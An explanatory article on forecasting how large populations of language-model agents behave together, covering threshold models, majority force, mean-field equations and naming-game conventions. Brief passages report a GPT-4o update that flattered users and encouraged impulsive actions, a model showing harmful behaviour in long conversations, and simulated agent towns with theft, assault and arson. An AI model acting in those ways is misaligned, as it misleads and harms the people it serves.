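# Predicting the collective behaviour of large populations of artificial agents

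## Deciding what to forecast, and from what

Forecasting the collective behaviour of artificial agents means predicting what a large number of AI programs will do together from how each of them behaves. Its methods come from statistical physics, economics and computer simulation. Researchers also have real populations to study. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together in a few days, as the newsletter Understanding AI recounts in *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. But benchmarks and safety evaluations almost always describe one agent responding on its own, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

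In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had groups of up to 1,000 copies of one language model choose between two labels, Opinion A and Opinion B. The labels meant nothing, so no copy had a reason to favour either. Each copy started with a random label. A computer then repeatedly picked one copy, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. In groups of 50, the copies of GPT-4 Turbo and of Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, while the copies of two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never did. GPT-4 Turbo also reached unanimity in the single run with 1,000 copies. All of these models are now several generations old.

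Asking one copy beforehand which label it preferred would not have helped predict the outcome, because a single copy had no preference and the group settled on a label by chance. Whether the group agreed at all depended on how strongly each copy followed the majority, a tendency that cannot be observed in a copy on its own.

An *agent* is a program, or an emulated mind (a computer model of a particular person's brain), that takes in information, makes choices and acts on them. A *population* is a group of agents whose choices can affect one another. An *aggregate outcome* is a quantity that describes the whole population, such as a price, a growth rate or the share of agents that hold an opinion. An agent's *response function* gives the probability that it makes a given choice, based on what it sees other agents do. An *agent-based model* is a simulation that computes an aggregate outcome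 from the rules and interactions of individual agents.

The same experiment can be unpredictable or almost perfectly predictable, depending on which aggregate outcome the forecaster chooses. De Marzo and colleagues count each agent holding label A as +1 and each holding label B as −1, and take the average, m = (N₊ − N₋)/N, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents holding each label and N is the total. If a model's copies always end up unanimous, m finishes at +1 or −1, and nobody can predict which better than a coin toss. But the level of agreement, which is m without its sign, finishes at 1 every time.

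### From individual behaviour to group behaviour

Sociologists noticed the gap between individual and group behaviour long before language models existed. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

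If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the instigator would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. No survey of attitudes would tell the two crowds apart, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

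The arithmetic behind the example is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share rioting at step t. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins at the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the first value where F(r) = r. In the original crowd F always runs one person ahead of the current number of rioters until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd F(1%) is 1%, so the process stops there.

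To check that the effect did not depend on evenly spaced thresholds, which are a contrived case, Granovetter repeated the calculation with a bell curve of thresholds around a mean of 25. As the spread of the curve widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold has not changed.

Chance in who turns up also limits forecasts. Even a forecaster who knew the threshold of everyone in a city could give only probabilities for the next crowd. Suppose the thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 99 and each crowd is a random draw of 100 inhabitants. The probability that a crowd contains no instigator (someone with threshold 0) is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability that it contains exactly one instigator but nobody with threshold 1 is about 0.14. So about half of crowds produce at most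 one rioter, although a forecast based on the city's full set of thresholds would be 100.

This sensitivity may be less severe for agents that behave somewhat randomly, as language models usually do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the threshold model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective result less sensitive to such perturbations, and so more predictable. In the altered crowd, for example, if people with threshold 2 have even a small chance of joining when they see one rioter, and get that chance repeatedly, one of them will eventually join, and the riot will then grow to 100. A threshold is a crude response function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and a smoother one can let a cascade continue past gaps that would otherwise stop it.

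The preferences of a single language model agent may not predict what a population of such agents will choose. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents meet in random pairs and rewarded both when they picked the same word. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents from four models had nearly identical preferences before any interaction, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", and populations of GPT and Llama agents on "his". The populations diverged because the models' agents reacted differently to the memory of earlier meetings, which a test of the first choice alone cannot measure.

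Several disciplines have methods for predicting a group's behaviour from a description of its members. Statistical physicists derive the state of a large population from the influence its members have on one another, and find the points at which that state changes abruptly. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reviews applications of this approach to opinions. Economists work out what agents with given aims and constraints will do once none of them can gain by changing course, so they can draw some conclusions about agents that nobody has yet been able to measure. Agent-based modellers simulate the agents instead of solving for an equilibrium. As Axtell and Farmer (2025) explain in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, the modeller gives each simulated agent its rules, lets the agents interact and observes the aggregate result.

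### What artificial agents change

Granovetter had to assume his thresholds. Outside small experiments, researchers usually have to infer how people respond to one another from records of what they did, where many causes are mixed together. With artificial agents, they can measure the response directly. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how likely an agent is to share a social media post when a given number of the accounts it follows have shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of numbers, or about two million times per post. The model had no memory of earlier queries, so its answers could not influence one another. No human subject would answer that many questions, and a person's earlier answers would affect later ones.

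Forecasting is also easier when the agents are copies of one model. Granovetter's crowd required 100 separate thresholds, and one wrong threshold ruined the forecast. A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions share a single response function, so one good set of measurements covers them all. This advantage shrinks as the copies accumulate different memories or work under different instructions. Even with identical copies, Baumann and Starnini could predict their simulated populations only when they tested the agent with the same information it would see in the population, including how many accounts it followed.

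An operator with more hardware can run the same agents faster, so elapsed time is a poor measure of how much they have interacted. For many purposes, it makes more sense to forecast in rounds of interaction and then convert to hours.

One serious disadvantage, however, is that a population of artificial agents, unlike a human one, can change its character from one day to the next. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Anyone who had measured the model's response function on 23 April would have had a forecast for a population that no longer existed by 26 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good and that a trial with a small number of users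 had seemed positive. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, which took about another day.

A provider can also change a model without announcing it, by pointing the existing name at an updated version, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two rounds of tests of ChatGPT-5 under one such name. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in long conversations; in October the ratio was roughly reversed. An older model, GPT-4o, scored much the same both times, which makes it less likely that the test itself had shifted. A measured response function therefore needs to be recorded with the model's version and the date of the test. Models with public weights are safer to work with here, because the forecaster can keep a copy that nobody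 else can alter.

### Forecasting the agents, not the people they resemble

Much research with populations of language models instead uses the agents as stand-ins for people, to guess how voters would react to a message or how a rumour would spread through a town. Researchers judge these simulations by how well they agree with human data, and count it as a flaw when an agent behaves unlike a person.

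When the artificial agents are themselves the subject, the forecast also has to get that same behaviour right. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) is an example of this second kind of work. It evaluates simplified models of agents against the recorded behaviour of language-model agents, not human behaviour.

Populations of artificial agents resemble human populations in some respects but not in others. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Macy, 2026) examined a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social media platform whose users are language models, covering 32,000 agents and seven million posts and interactions. Like people, the agents tended to connect with similar agents and to influence one another, but their toxic posts followed different structural patterns from those of humans. A forecaster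 who relied entirely on human sociology would have been right about the first finding and wrong about the second, and could not have known in advance which was which. Human studies remain a good source of hypotheses, but forecasts need to be based on data from the agents themselves.

### Four kinds of forecast

Suppose someone must predict what share of the thousand copies will finish with label A, for a model whose copies always become unanimous. The average over many runs, 50%, is a bad *single-value* forecast because no run ends there. A *distribution over outcomes* is better, assigning a probability of one half to 0% and one half to 100%. A forecast of the *regime*, the general type of state the population ends up in, can be more confident still, because every run ends in consensus. A *conditional scenario* describes what follows if a given condition holds, for instance that the group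 will not agree if the operator swaps in a model that barely follows the majority.

A forecast can be a single value when chance averages out. Flint and colleagues found that once a population passes a certain size, which varies with the model and the available words, every run that reaches consensus ends on the same word. Below that size, repeated runs end on different words, so the forecast should be a distribution. Modellers get one from an agent-based model by running it many times with different random numbers, because, as Axtell and Farmer point out, a run with the same starting state and the same stream of random numbers always gives the same result.

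A forecast of a population's regime is less precise than a numerical estimate, but it is often still correct despite errors that would make the estimate useless. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 communities of agents that exchanged messages over eight rounds about mathematics problems or political statements. Some agents never changed position, some switched once and others kept switching back and forth. The communities nevertheless fell into three regimes: indifference, where agents hold only weak opinions; polarization, where committed agents form opposing camps; and consensus.

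Collapse is another regime, and perhaps the one operators would most like to predict. The company Emergence AI put ten agents into a virtual town and repeated this with different models under the same conditions. According to the Romanian news report *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, the town of Claude agents wrote a constitution and recorded no crimes, while every agent in the GPT-5 Mini town was gone within seven days. The Grok 4.1 Fast town collapsed after thefts, more than 100 assaults and six arson attacks. But as Granovetter's random crowds show, a single case can mislead, and with one run per model, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the models and how much to luck.

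Conditional scenarios need more care because they are easily mistaken for predictions. The IPCC (2018), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, separates a climate prediction, which estimates what will happen, from a projection, which depends on assumptions about emissions and economic development that may never come true. Its data centre states in *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* that a scenario "is not a forecast" but one picture of how the future could unfold. A conditional scenario does predict a link between the assumption and the result. Critics can dispute that link, and sometimes test it, even if the assumption never holds.

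The kind of forecast to use depends largely on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Over a few hours, the model version, the instructions and the pattern of contacts can all stay fixed, so a measured response function still applies and single values or distributions are reasonable. Over years it will not apply, because the models change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, and generations of newer models have replaced it since. At that range a forecaster can still say something about regimes, or give wide distributions for quantities such as the number of agents in use, which can be forecast partly from trends in cost and hardware. For a whole future society of artificial minds, there is no agent to query and no past case to count, so forecasters can offer only conditional scenarios. The value of those scenarios depends on how openly their assumptions are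 stated and how well their conclusions follow.

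## Measuring one agent and predicting a group in which all see all

Forecasting is simplest when every agent can see what every other agent has chosen. De Marzo and colleagues studied such a group in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (Science Advances, 2026), where agents chose between two meaningless labels. Before running such a group, a forecaster can measure a single agent's response function, put it into a short equation and calculate how far the group will agree.

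### Measuring the pull of the majority

The forecaster writes a list of, say, 49 other agents, each with a random name such as X7v and one of the two labels, and asks the model to choose a label to support. Repeating the question many times with the same mix of labels gives the probability of choosing A for that mix, and doing this for other mixes gives the response function. De Marzo's prompt called the other agents "your friends" but did not tell the agent to agree with them. It also left out the agent's own current label.

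The average opinion m, which runs from −1 (all B) to +1 (all A), describes the mix. If 60% hold A, m is 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing A closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0. The number β is the *majority force*, which measures how strongly the more popular label attracts an agent. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and at very high β it always picks the more popular label. When 60% of the others hold A, an agent with a β of 0.9 chooses A 59% of the time. With a β of 1.5 the figure is 65%, and with a β of 3 it is 77%.

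The curve fitted nine of the ten models in the study. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose agents went slightly against small majorities. Most models also preferred some labels for their own sake, such as "Yes" over "No". The researchers therefore used the letters k and z and swapped them at random between updates, so that any preference for one letter would cancel out. Swapping did not work for "Yes" and "No" because the preference was too strong.

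The wording of the prompt can also change the curve. GPT-4 Turbo produced much the same curve with all five versions of the prompt, but Llama 3 70B produced a very different one with two of them. A value of β therefore describes a model together with its prompt.

The test also has to expose the agent to a whole group. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how far agents moved toward the opinion of a single neighbour and then ran discussions among six agents. The one-on-one measurement did not correctly predict which models would converge most. DeepSeek's agents yielded most to one neighbour but stayed far apart in discussion, while Claude and GPT agents yielded least and converged. Yang then measured how far agents yielded to a group, which was a better predictor. Models that yielded more tended to end with smaller differences of opinion (a correlation of −0.70 across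 16 models). Baumann and Starnini found that the number of others an agent sees also matters.

### Why the majority force has to exceed 1

*Mean-field theory* predicts a group's behaviour from measurements of one agent by replacing the many influences on each agent with their average. This is a simplification in most populations, but it is nearly exact when every agent sees all the others, because each one then responds to the average of the rest.

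Suppose the group leans slightly toward A, with m = 0.1. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the next agent's choice will average tanh(0.1β). For β = 0.9 this is 0.090, which is less than 0.1, so each update tends to shrink the lean. For β = 1.5 it is 0.149, so each update tends to enlarge it. The dividing line is β = 1, because tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm when m is small. The group keeps returning to an even split when β is below 1, but any chance lean toward either label grows when β is above 1.

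The growth stops when the agents' choices reproduce the average they are responding to:

m = tanh(βm).

The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but repeated substitution solves it quickly. For β = 1.5, a starting guess of 0.5 gives 0.64, then 0.74, then 0.80, and the values settle at about 0.86. For β = 0.9, every starting guess shrinks to 0. For β above 1, the solutions come in pairs, such as 0.86 and −0.86, one for each label.

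| Majority force β | Final m (without sign) | Share holding the majority label | Average dissenters among 50 | Average dissenters among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% (no majority) | 25 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% | 12 | 250 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | 3.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Physicists know this calculation as the Curie–Weiss model, the simplest model of a magnet. Each atom points up or down and responds to the average direction of all the others, and β is the inverse of the temperature. A hot magnet has a low β and no overall direction. As it cools past the critical temperature, most of its atoms line up. The equation also applies to language models, but it does not explain why they follow majorities. El and colleagues fitted a richer model of the same family to groups of 32 agents that argued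 by exchanging messages, and could predict from the agents' initial opinions how those opinions would develop.

### Why unanimity is harder in a large group

A β of 1.5 produces a large majority but not unanimity, because about 7% of the agents dissent at any moment. When β is high, the share of dissenters is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) of them. This number falls below one when

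β > (ln N)/2,

which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues arrive at the same line by asking when ordinary fluctuations in m are large enough to carry it all the way to 1.

Above the line, the time to agree grows only with the logarithm of N. From an even start, chance soon produces a lean of about 1/√N. The lean then grows by a constant factor per round (the time in which each agent updates once on average), so it becomes large after a number of rounds proportional to ln N. After that, nearly every dissenter who gets a turn switches sides. The number of dissenters therefore shrinks by a constant factor per round, and removing them all also takes a number of rounds proportional to ln N. GPT-4 Turbo matched the times predicted for β = 3.75. At that value, this reasoning implies that 1,000 agents need only about twice as many rounds as 50.

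Below the line, new dissenters appear as fast as old ones convert, so the group is unanimous only when it happens to have no dissenters. If each agent independently dissented 7% of the time, as at β = 1.5, the chance of finding no dissenter among 50 agents would be about 2.5%. Among 1,000 agents it would be about one in 10³². Real agents influence one another, which makes unanimity somewhat more likely, but the chance still shrinks exponentially as the group grows, and the expected wait grows exponentially too. Llama 3 70B was below the line with 50 agents, and its groups moved clearly toward agreement but did not become unanimous within ten rounds.

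### Critical group sizes

For most of the models, the majority force β also fell as the group grew, even though a larger group needs a stronger force to reach agreement. The *critical group size* for agreement is the size at which β equals (ln N)/2. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above (ln N)/2 at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study, so the researchers found no critical size for it.

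Another simulation illustrates the limit for Llama 3 70B. It started with 150 agents and split any group that failed to agree into its two camps, and each camp then started again on its own. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. One group that agreed had 25 members.

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so nobody should apply these limits to a population running today. Some of the evidence is also limited, with GPT-4 Turbo timed in only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. The estimates of the largest limits depend on very rare choices. At β = 3.45, an agent facing a unanimous group dissents about once in a thousand answers, so a few hundred queries give little evidence of whether the real rate is half or twice that.

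The word "critical" can also mislead, because a group well above the critical size can still agree almost completely. With β fixed at 4, the critical size would be about 3,000 agents. A group of 10,000 would almost never be unanimous, but it would have only about three dissenters at a time. Someone forecasting a vote can ignore them and should use m rather than the critical size. The critical size matters when a single dissenter can block a decision.

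The set-up was also deliberately simple. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory, reward or correct answer to find, and that De Marzo regards majority-following as only a basic ingredient of coordination. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make agreement easier, but the experiment did not test this.

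### The dispute over what causes the limit

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) argues that the limit comes from misreading long lists. Itkin repeated the measurement on six models with the original prompt. A majority of three to one had its full effect at every group size, and only slight majorities lost influence as the list grew. When Itkin added the tally of each label to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline in β disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model, whose β stayed near 1.9, showed no decline even without the tally. If Itkin is right, an operator could remove the limit by giving the agents a vote count instead of a list.

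De Marzo and colleagues had tested this explanation and rejected it. They gave the models sequences of up to 501 letters and asked which letter was more common. On nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo agents barely followed majorities in the group experiment. The researchers concluded that the decline comes from the social nature of the prompt.

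One of Itkin's own checks seems to favour their view. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, the decline disappeared as well. Itkin counts this as support, because it suggests that the length of the prompt did not cause the decline. But if GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when that is the whole task, misreading alone cannot explain why its agents stop following the majority. Perhaps the older models could count but often did not when asked for an opinion, which would explain why the tally helped. However, Itkin acknowledges that the tally also added a sentence to the prompt and may have drawn attention to the majority, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

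Itkin's critical sizes of about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo are not comparable with the original 80 and 1,000, because the limit is defined differently. Itkin sets it where β falls to 1 and the group loses any lasting majority, while De Marzo and colleagues set it where β meets (ln N)/2 and the group loses unanimity. For example, the DeepSeek model, with β constant at 1.9, has no limit by Itkin's definition but a limit of about 45 agents by the original one. Itkin also warns that the method overestimates β in small groups.

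### Whether newer models still follow the majority

The decline in β with group size does not seem to hold generally. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority force stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew.

Current models still follow majorities, though not towards every answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to complete a sentence. They then told each model that other participants had all chosen a word it liked less. With ten other participants, the share of answers giving that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model sometimes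 chose the word without hearing from others. The rise was 30 points for a word of similar meaning that the model had never chosen, and zero for a word of very different meaning. Increasing the number of other participants from five to ten made little difference, which fits the equation's assumption that agents respond to the share of others holding an opinion, although increasing it from one to five strengthened the effect.

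It is less clear whether more capable models follow the majority more. They did in both of De Marzo's studies, but *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In that study, 168,480 agents from 13 models chose and recommended songs. Most of the agents saw running totals of earlier recommendations, but a smaller comparison group for each model did not. All the models herded, but those that scored higher on a general intelligence index herded less. One possible reason is that songs, unlike meaningless labels, have lyrics to judge, and the more capable models may have relied more on their own judgement. A forecast therefore has to include what the agents would prefer if the group did not lean either way.

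### How well-behaved agents end up in a bad collective state

In the conformity study, De Marzo and colleagues add such a preference to the response function:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The bias h is positive when the agents lean toward option A and negative when they lean toward B. An h of 0.2 has the same effect as raising the share that appears to hold A by ten percentage points. The group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)].

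A forecaster who doesn't measure h can mistake a shared preference for majority-following. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of three small open models on a grid where each copy saw the "yes" or "no" answers of four neighbours. At low sampling temperatures the copies largely agreed, but mostly because they shared a preference for one answer, and that kind of agreement would remain if they could not see one another. Copies of one model, Phi-4 Mini, hardly responded to their neighbours.

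When the majority force is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the group has two stable states, one of which goes against the agents' own preference. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, each agent facing an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly divided ends with about 99% on A. The other stable state is at m = −0.87, where 94% hold B. The boundary between the two is at m = −0.43, so if more than about 72% of the agents start with B, the group will probably settle on B, even though a test of any single agent would show a clear preference for A.

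De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political. The equation allowed a stable state of this kind for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To check the predictions, they took 20 pairs per model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model did not favour. The calculated boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned. They call the trapped groups "misaligned", but this means only that the groups hold the opposite opinion to the one the same agents choose from an even start. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the original preference was good.

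A group with two stable states also shows *hysteresis*, meaning that its state depends on its history, so removing the cause of a change does not reverse it. De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated this with 50 Gemma agents that favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification. They added 35 stubborn agents that always supported biological sex classification, waited for the others to switch, and then removed the stubborn agents. The original 50 did not switch back. The researchers repeated the experiment with renewable and fossil energy, using 225 stubborn agents, but the group returned to renewables as soon as these were removed. The bias for that pair was too strong to allow a second stable state.

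Each of the 50 agents responded only to the others' current choices, with no memory of the stubborn agents, and those choices preserved the effect. A forecaster therefore needs to know the group's starting state as well as β and h. The trapped state is *metastable*, meaning that a large enough chance fluctuation would eventually end it, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents.

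An operator who wants to free such a group has to push it back across the boundary. In the example with β = 2, removing whatever tipped the group would leave 94% on B, and the operator would have to switch more than a fifth of all agents to A before the rest followed. Hiding the agents' choices from one another for one round could be easier. If agents that see no choices behave as they do when facing an even split, about 69% would pick A, and the majority force would carry the group to A once the choices were visible again.

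## Predicting which convention a population adopts as it grows

Many agents interact with only a few others at a time and never see what the rest of the population is doing. They can still settle on a *convention*, one of several equally good options that members of a population use because other members do.

### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with the *naming game*, in which two agents score points by choosing the same word without consulting each other. In the version for language models, a computer repeats these steps:

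1. It picks two agents at random.
2. It sends each agent the rules, the available words in random order and a record of that agent's last five meetings, with both players' words and the points scored.
3. Each agent chooses a word without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. The computer adds the meeting to both memories and drops the oldest one if a memory now holds more than five.

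The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and does not mention a population. Agents earn no points for agreement across the whole group. All memories start empty, so an agent's first choice reflects only its preference. A *round* is N meetings in a group of N agents, so each agent takes part in two meetings per round on average.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 copies of one model play the game with ten letters as the words. With each of four models, groups came to share a single letter. This took about 15 rounds or fewer for three of the models and longer for Llama 2 70B, the oldest. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

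### How unbiased agents form a biased group

The researchers then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Single agents with empty memories chose each letter about half the time. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents, all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents settled on M. So did 26 of 40 groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but this is much weaker evidence of a preference for M, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Ashery and colleagues use the term *collective bias* for a group's tendency to favour one option in a way that its members' initial preferences do not explain.

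The bias comes from how agents react to mixed experiences. After its first meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always uses the letter its partner has just used, repeating its own letter after a match (99.4% of the time) and switching after a mismatch (97.3%). It treats the two letters nearly alike in this second choice, but not in the third. An agent that has failed with M and then with Q goes back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the likely histories at this point, agents choose M 56.3% of the time. Agents then meet M more often, which makes them more likely to use it.

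A sample of 10,000 first choices cannot rule out an initial preference of about one percentage point, but a preference that small is far from enough to fully explain the difference between 84.8% and 45.1%. Training the model to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause either. The version of Llama 3.1 without that training was almost neutral between one pair of random strings on the first choice, yet by the second choice it already favoured one of them 63% of the time.

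### Simulating any group size from 1,365 probabilities

Playing the game directly is slow because every meeting requires two answers from a language model. Flint and colleagues avoided this by listing every memory an agent could have in a game with two words. Each player uses one of two words, so a remembered meeting has four possible contents. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five meetings and 341 shorter ones, including the empty memory, for a total of 1,365.

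For each memory, the researchers read the model's probability of choosing each word and stored it. A simulated agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and uses them to draw a word at random. The stored probabilities fully describe how the agent responds in this game, so the simulation no longer needs the model. According to Quadir, the team simulated groups of two to a million agents.

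To check the method, Flint and colleagues gave Phi-4 each of the 64 possible memories of three meetings 1,000 times. Its choices differed significantly from the stored probabilities in four cases, about as many as expected by chance at the 5% level. Games played directly by Phi-4 and Llama agents at several group sizes also gave results close to the simulated ones. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which extends the game to networks, reports a similarly close match.

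The main study covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, with 11 pairs of words, many of them names of social groups. In groups of 24, the collective choice departed from the individual preference in three ways, which the researchers illustrate with GPT-4o and Llama:

- *Amplified*: agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" more often than a single agent did.
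- *Created*: agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- *Reversed*: agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that usually settled on "gay".

"No preference" here means the first choice was within about one percentage point of 50%. The researchers call all three effects "collective misalignment", by which they mean a mismatch between the agents' preferences and the group's choice, not a conflict with human values.

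### Why larger groups are more predictable

Larger groups settled on the favoured word more often. With GPT-4o and the word pair White/African, Flint and colleagues report that the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 62.6% in the smallest of four group sizes to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the groups grew.

The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Size could also change which word the population adopted. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups.

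In a small group, a word that gains an early lead soon fills most of the agents' memories, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. Early leads come partly from luck and partly from the agents' first preferences. In a large group, the luck mostly averages out, so neither word gets far ahead at first, which leaves time for the agents' reactions to their memories to determine the outcome.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, derives a formula for this change from a simpler model. One agent says a word, and a listener moves a fraction α of the way towards always using that word. If speakers have a slight constant bias h towards one of two words, the probability that this word wins in a group of N is about

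1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α)).

Suppose α is 0.5 and h is 0.02, which raises an undecided speaker's chance of using the favoured word from 50% to 50.5%. The favoured word then wins 58% of the time among 8 agents, 73% among 25 and 98% among 100. The outcome shifts from luck to near-certainty around N = α/h, which is 25 agents here. A bias too small to notice when testing one agent can therefore decide the outcome for a large group. In Tanaka's runs with GPT-4o, some groups of 8 chose "Dog" and others chose "Cat", while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

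The formula cannot predict a reversal, because a constant bias only helps the word that agents already prefer. Predicting one requires knowing how agents react to each possible memory.

How long agreement takes also depends on whether anything besides luck favours a word. In Tanaka's experiments with neutral labels and no rewards, the number of rounds that GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 groups needed grew roughly in proportion to group size. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, the typical number of rounds levelled off in large groups that reached consensus.

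### Calculating the outcome in a very large group

When chance averages out, an equation can replace the simulation. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, one of the 1,365. Flint and colleagues describe how this share changes with

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where time t counts meetings per agent. The first term is negative because every agent in state k gets a new memory at its next meeting. The double sum adds up the ways of arriving in state k. An agent in state i meets a partner in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the agent leaves that meeting in state k. Because partners are random, this mean-field calculation becomes exact as the group grows without limit.

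The stored choice probabilities determine Pₖ(i, j). For example, a Llama 3.1 agent whose only memory is of playing Q against M chooses M 95.1% of the time. A partner that remembers only a match on M chooses M 99.0% of the time. When the two meet, the probability that the agent adds a match on M to its memory is therefore 0.951 × 0.990, or 94%. The other three possible pairs of choices lead to three other memories.

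A *fixed point* is a set of shares that no longer changes, so dxₖ/dt = 0 for every k. Consensus is a fixed point if every agent remembers five matches on the same word and agents with that memory never choose the other word. With two words, there are two such points, one for each word.

A group stays at a fixed point only if that point is *stable*. To test stability, the researchers calculated what happens when a few agents have different memories from the rest. A small disturbance eventually changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the equations near the fixed point (the growth rate of the most persistent kind of disturbance). For GPT-4o, λ is −0.616 at consensus on "White" and −0.918 at consensus on "African". Both are stable, since disturbances shrink by about 46% and 60% respectively for each meeting per agent. For Llama, λ is +0.255 at consensus on "straight",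 so a few agents with different memories are enough to start moving the group away from it.

Both consensus states were stable for all 11 pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but for only two pairs with Llama. When both are stable, each has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the group reaches that consensus. All groups in the study started with empty memories, so a very large group always follows the same path into the same basin, while a smaller one can cross into the other basin by chance.

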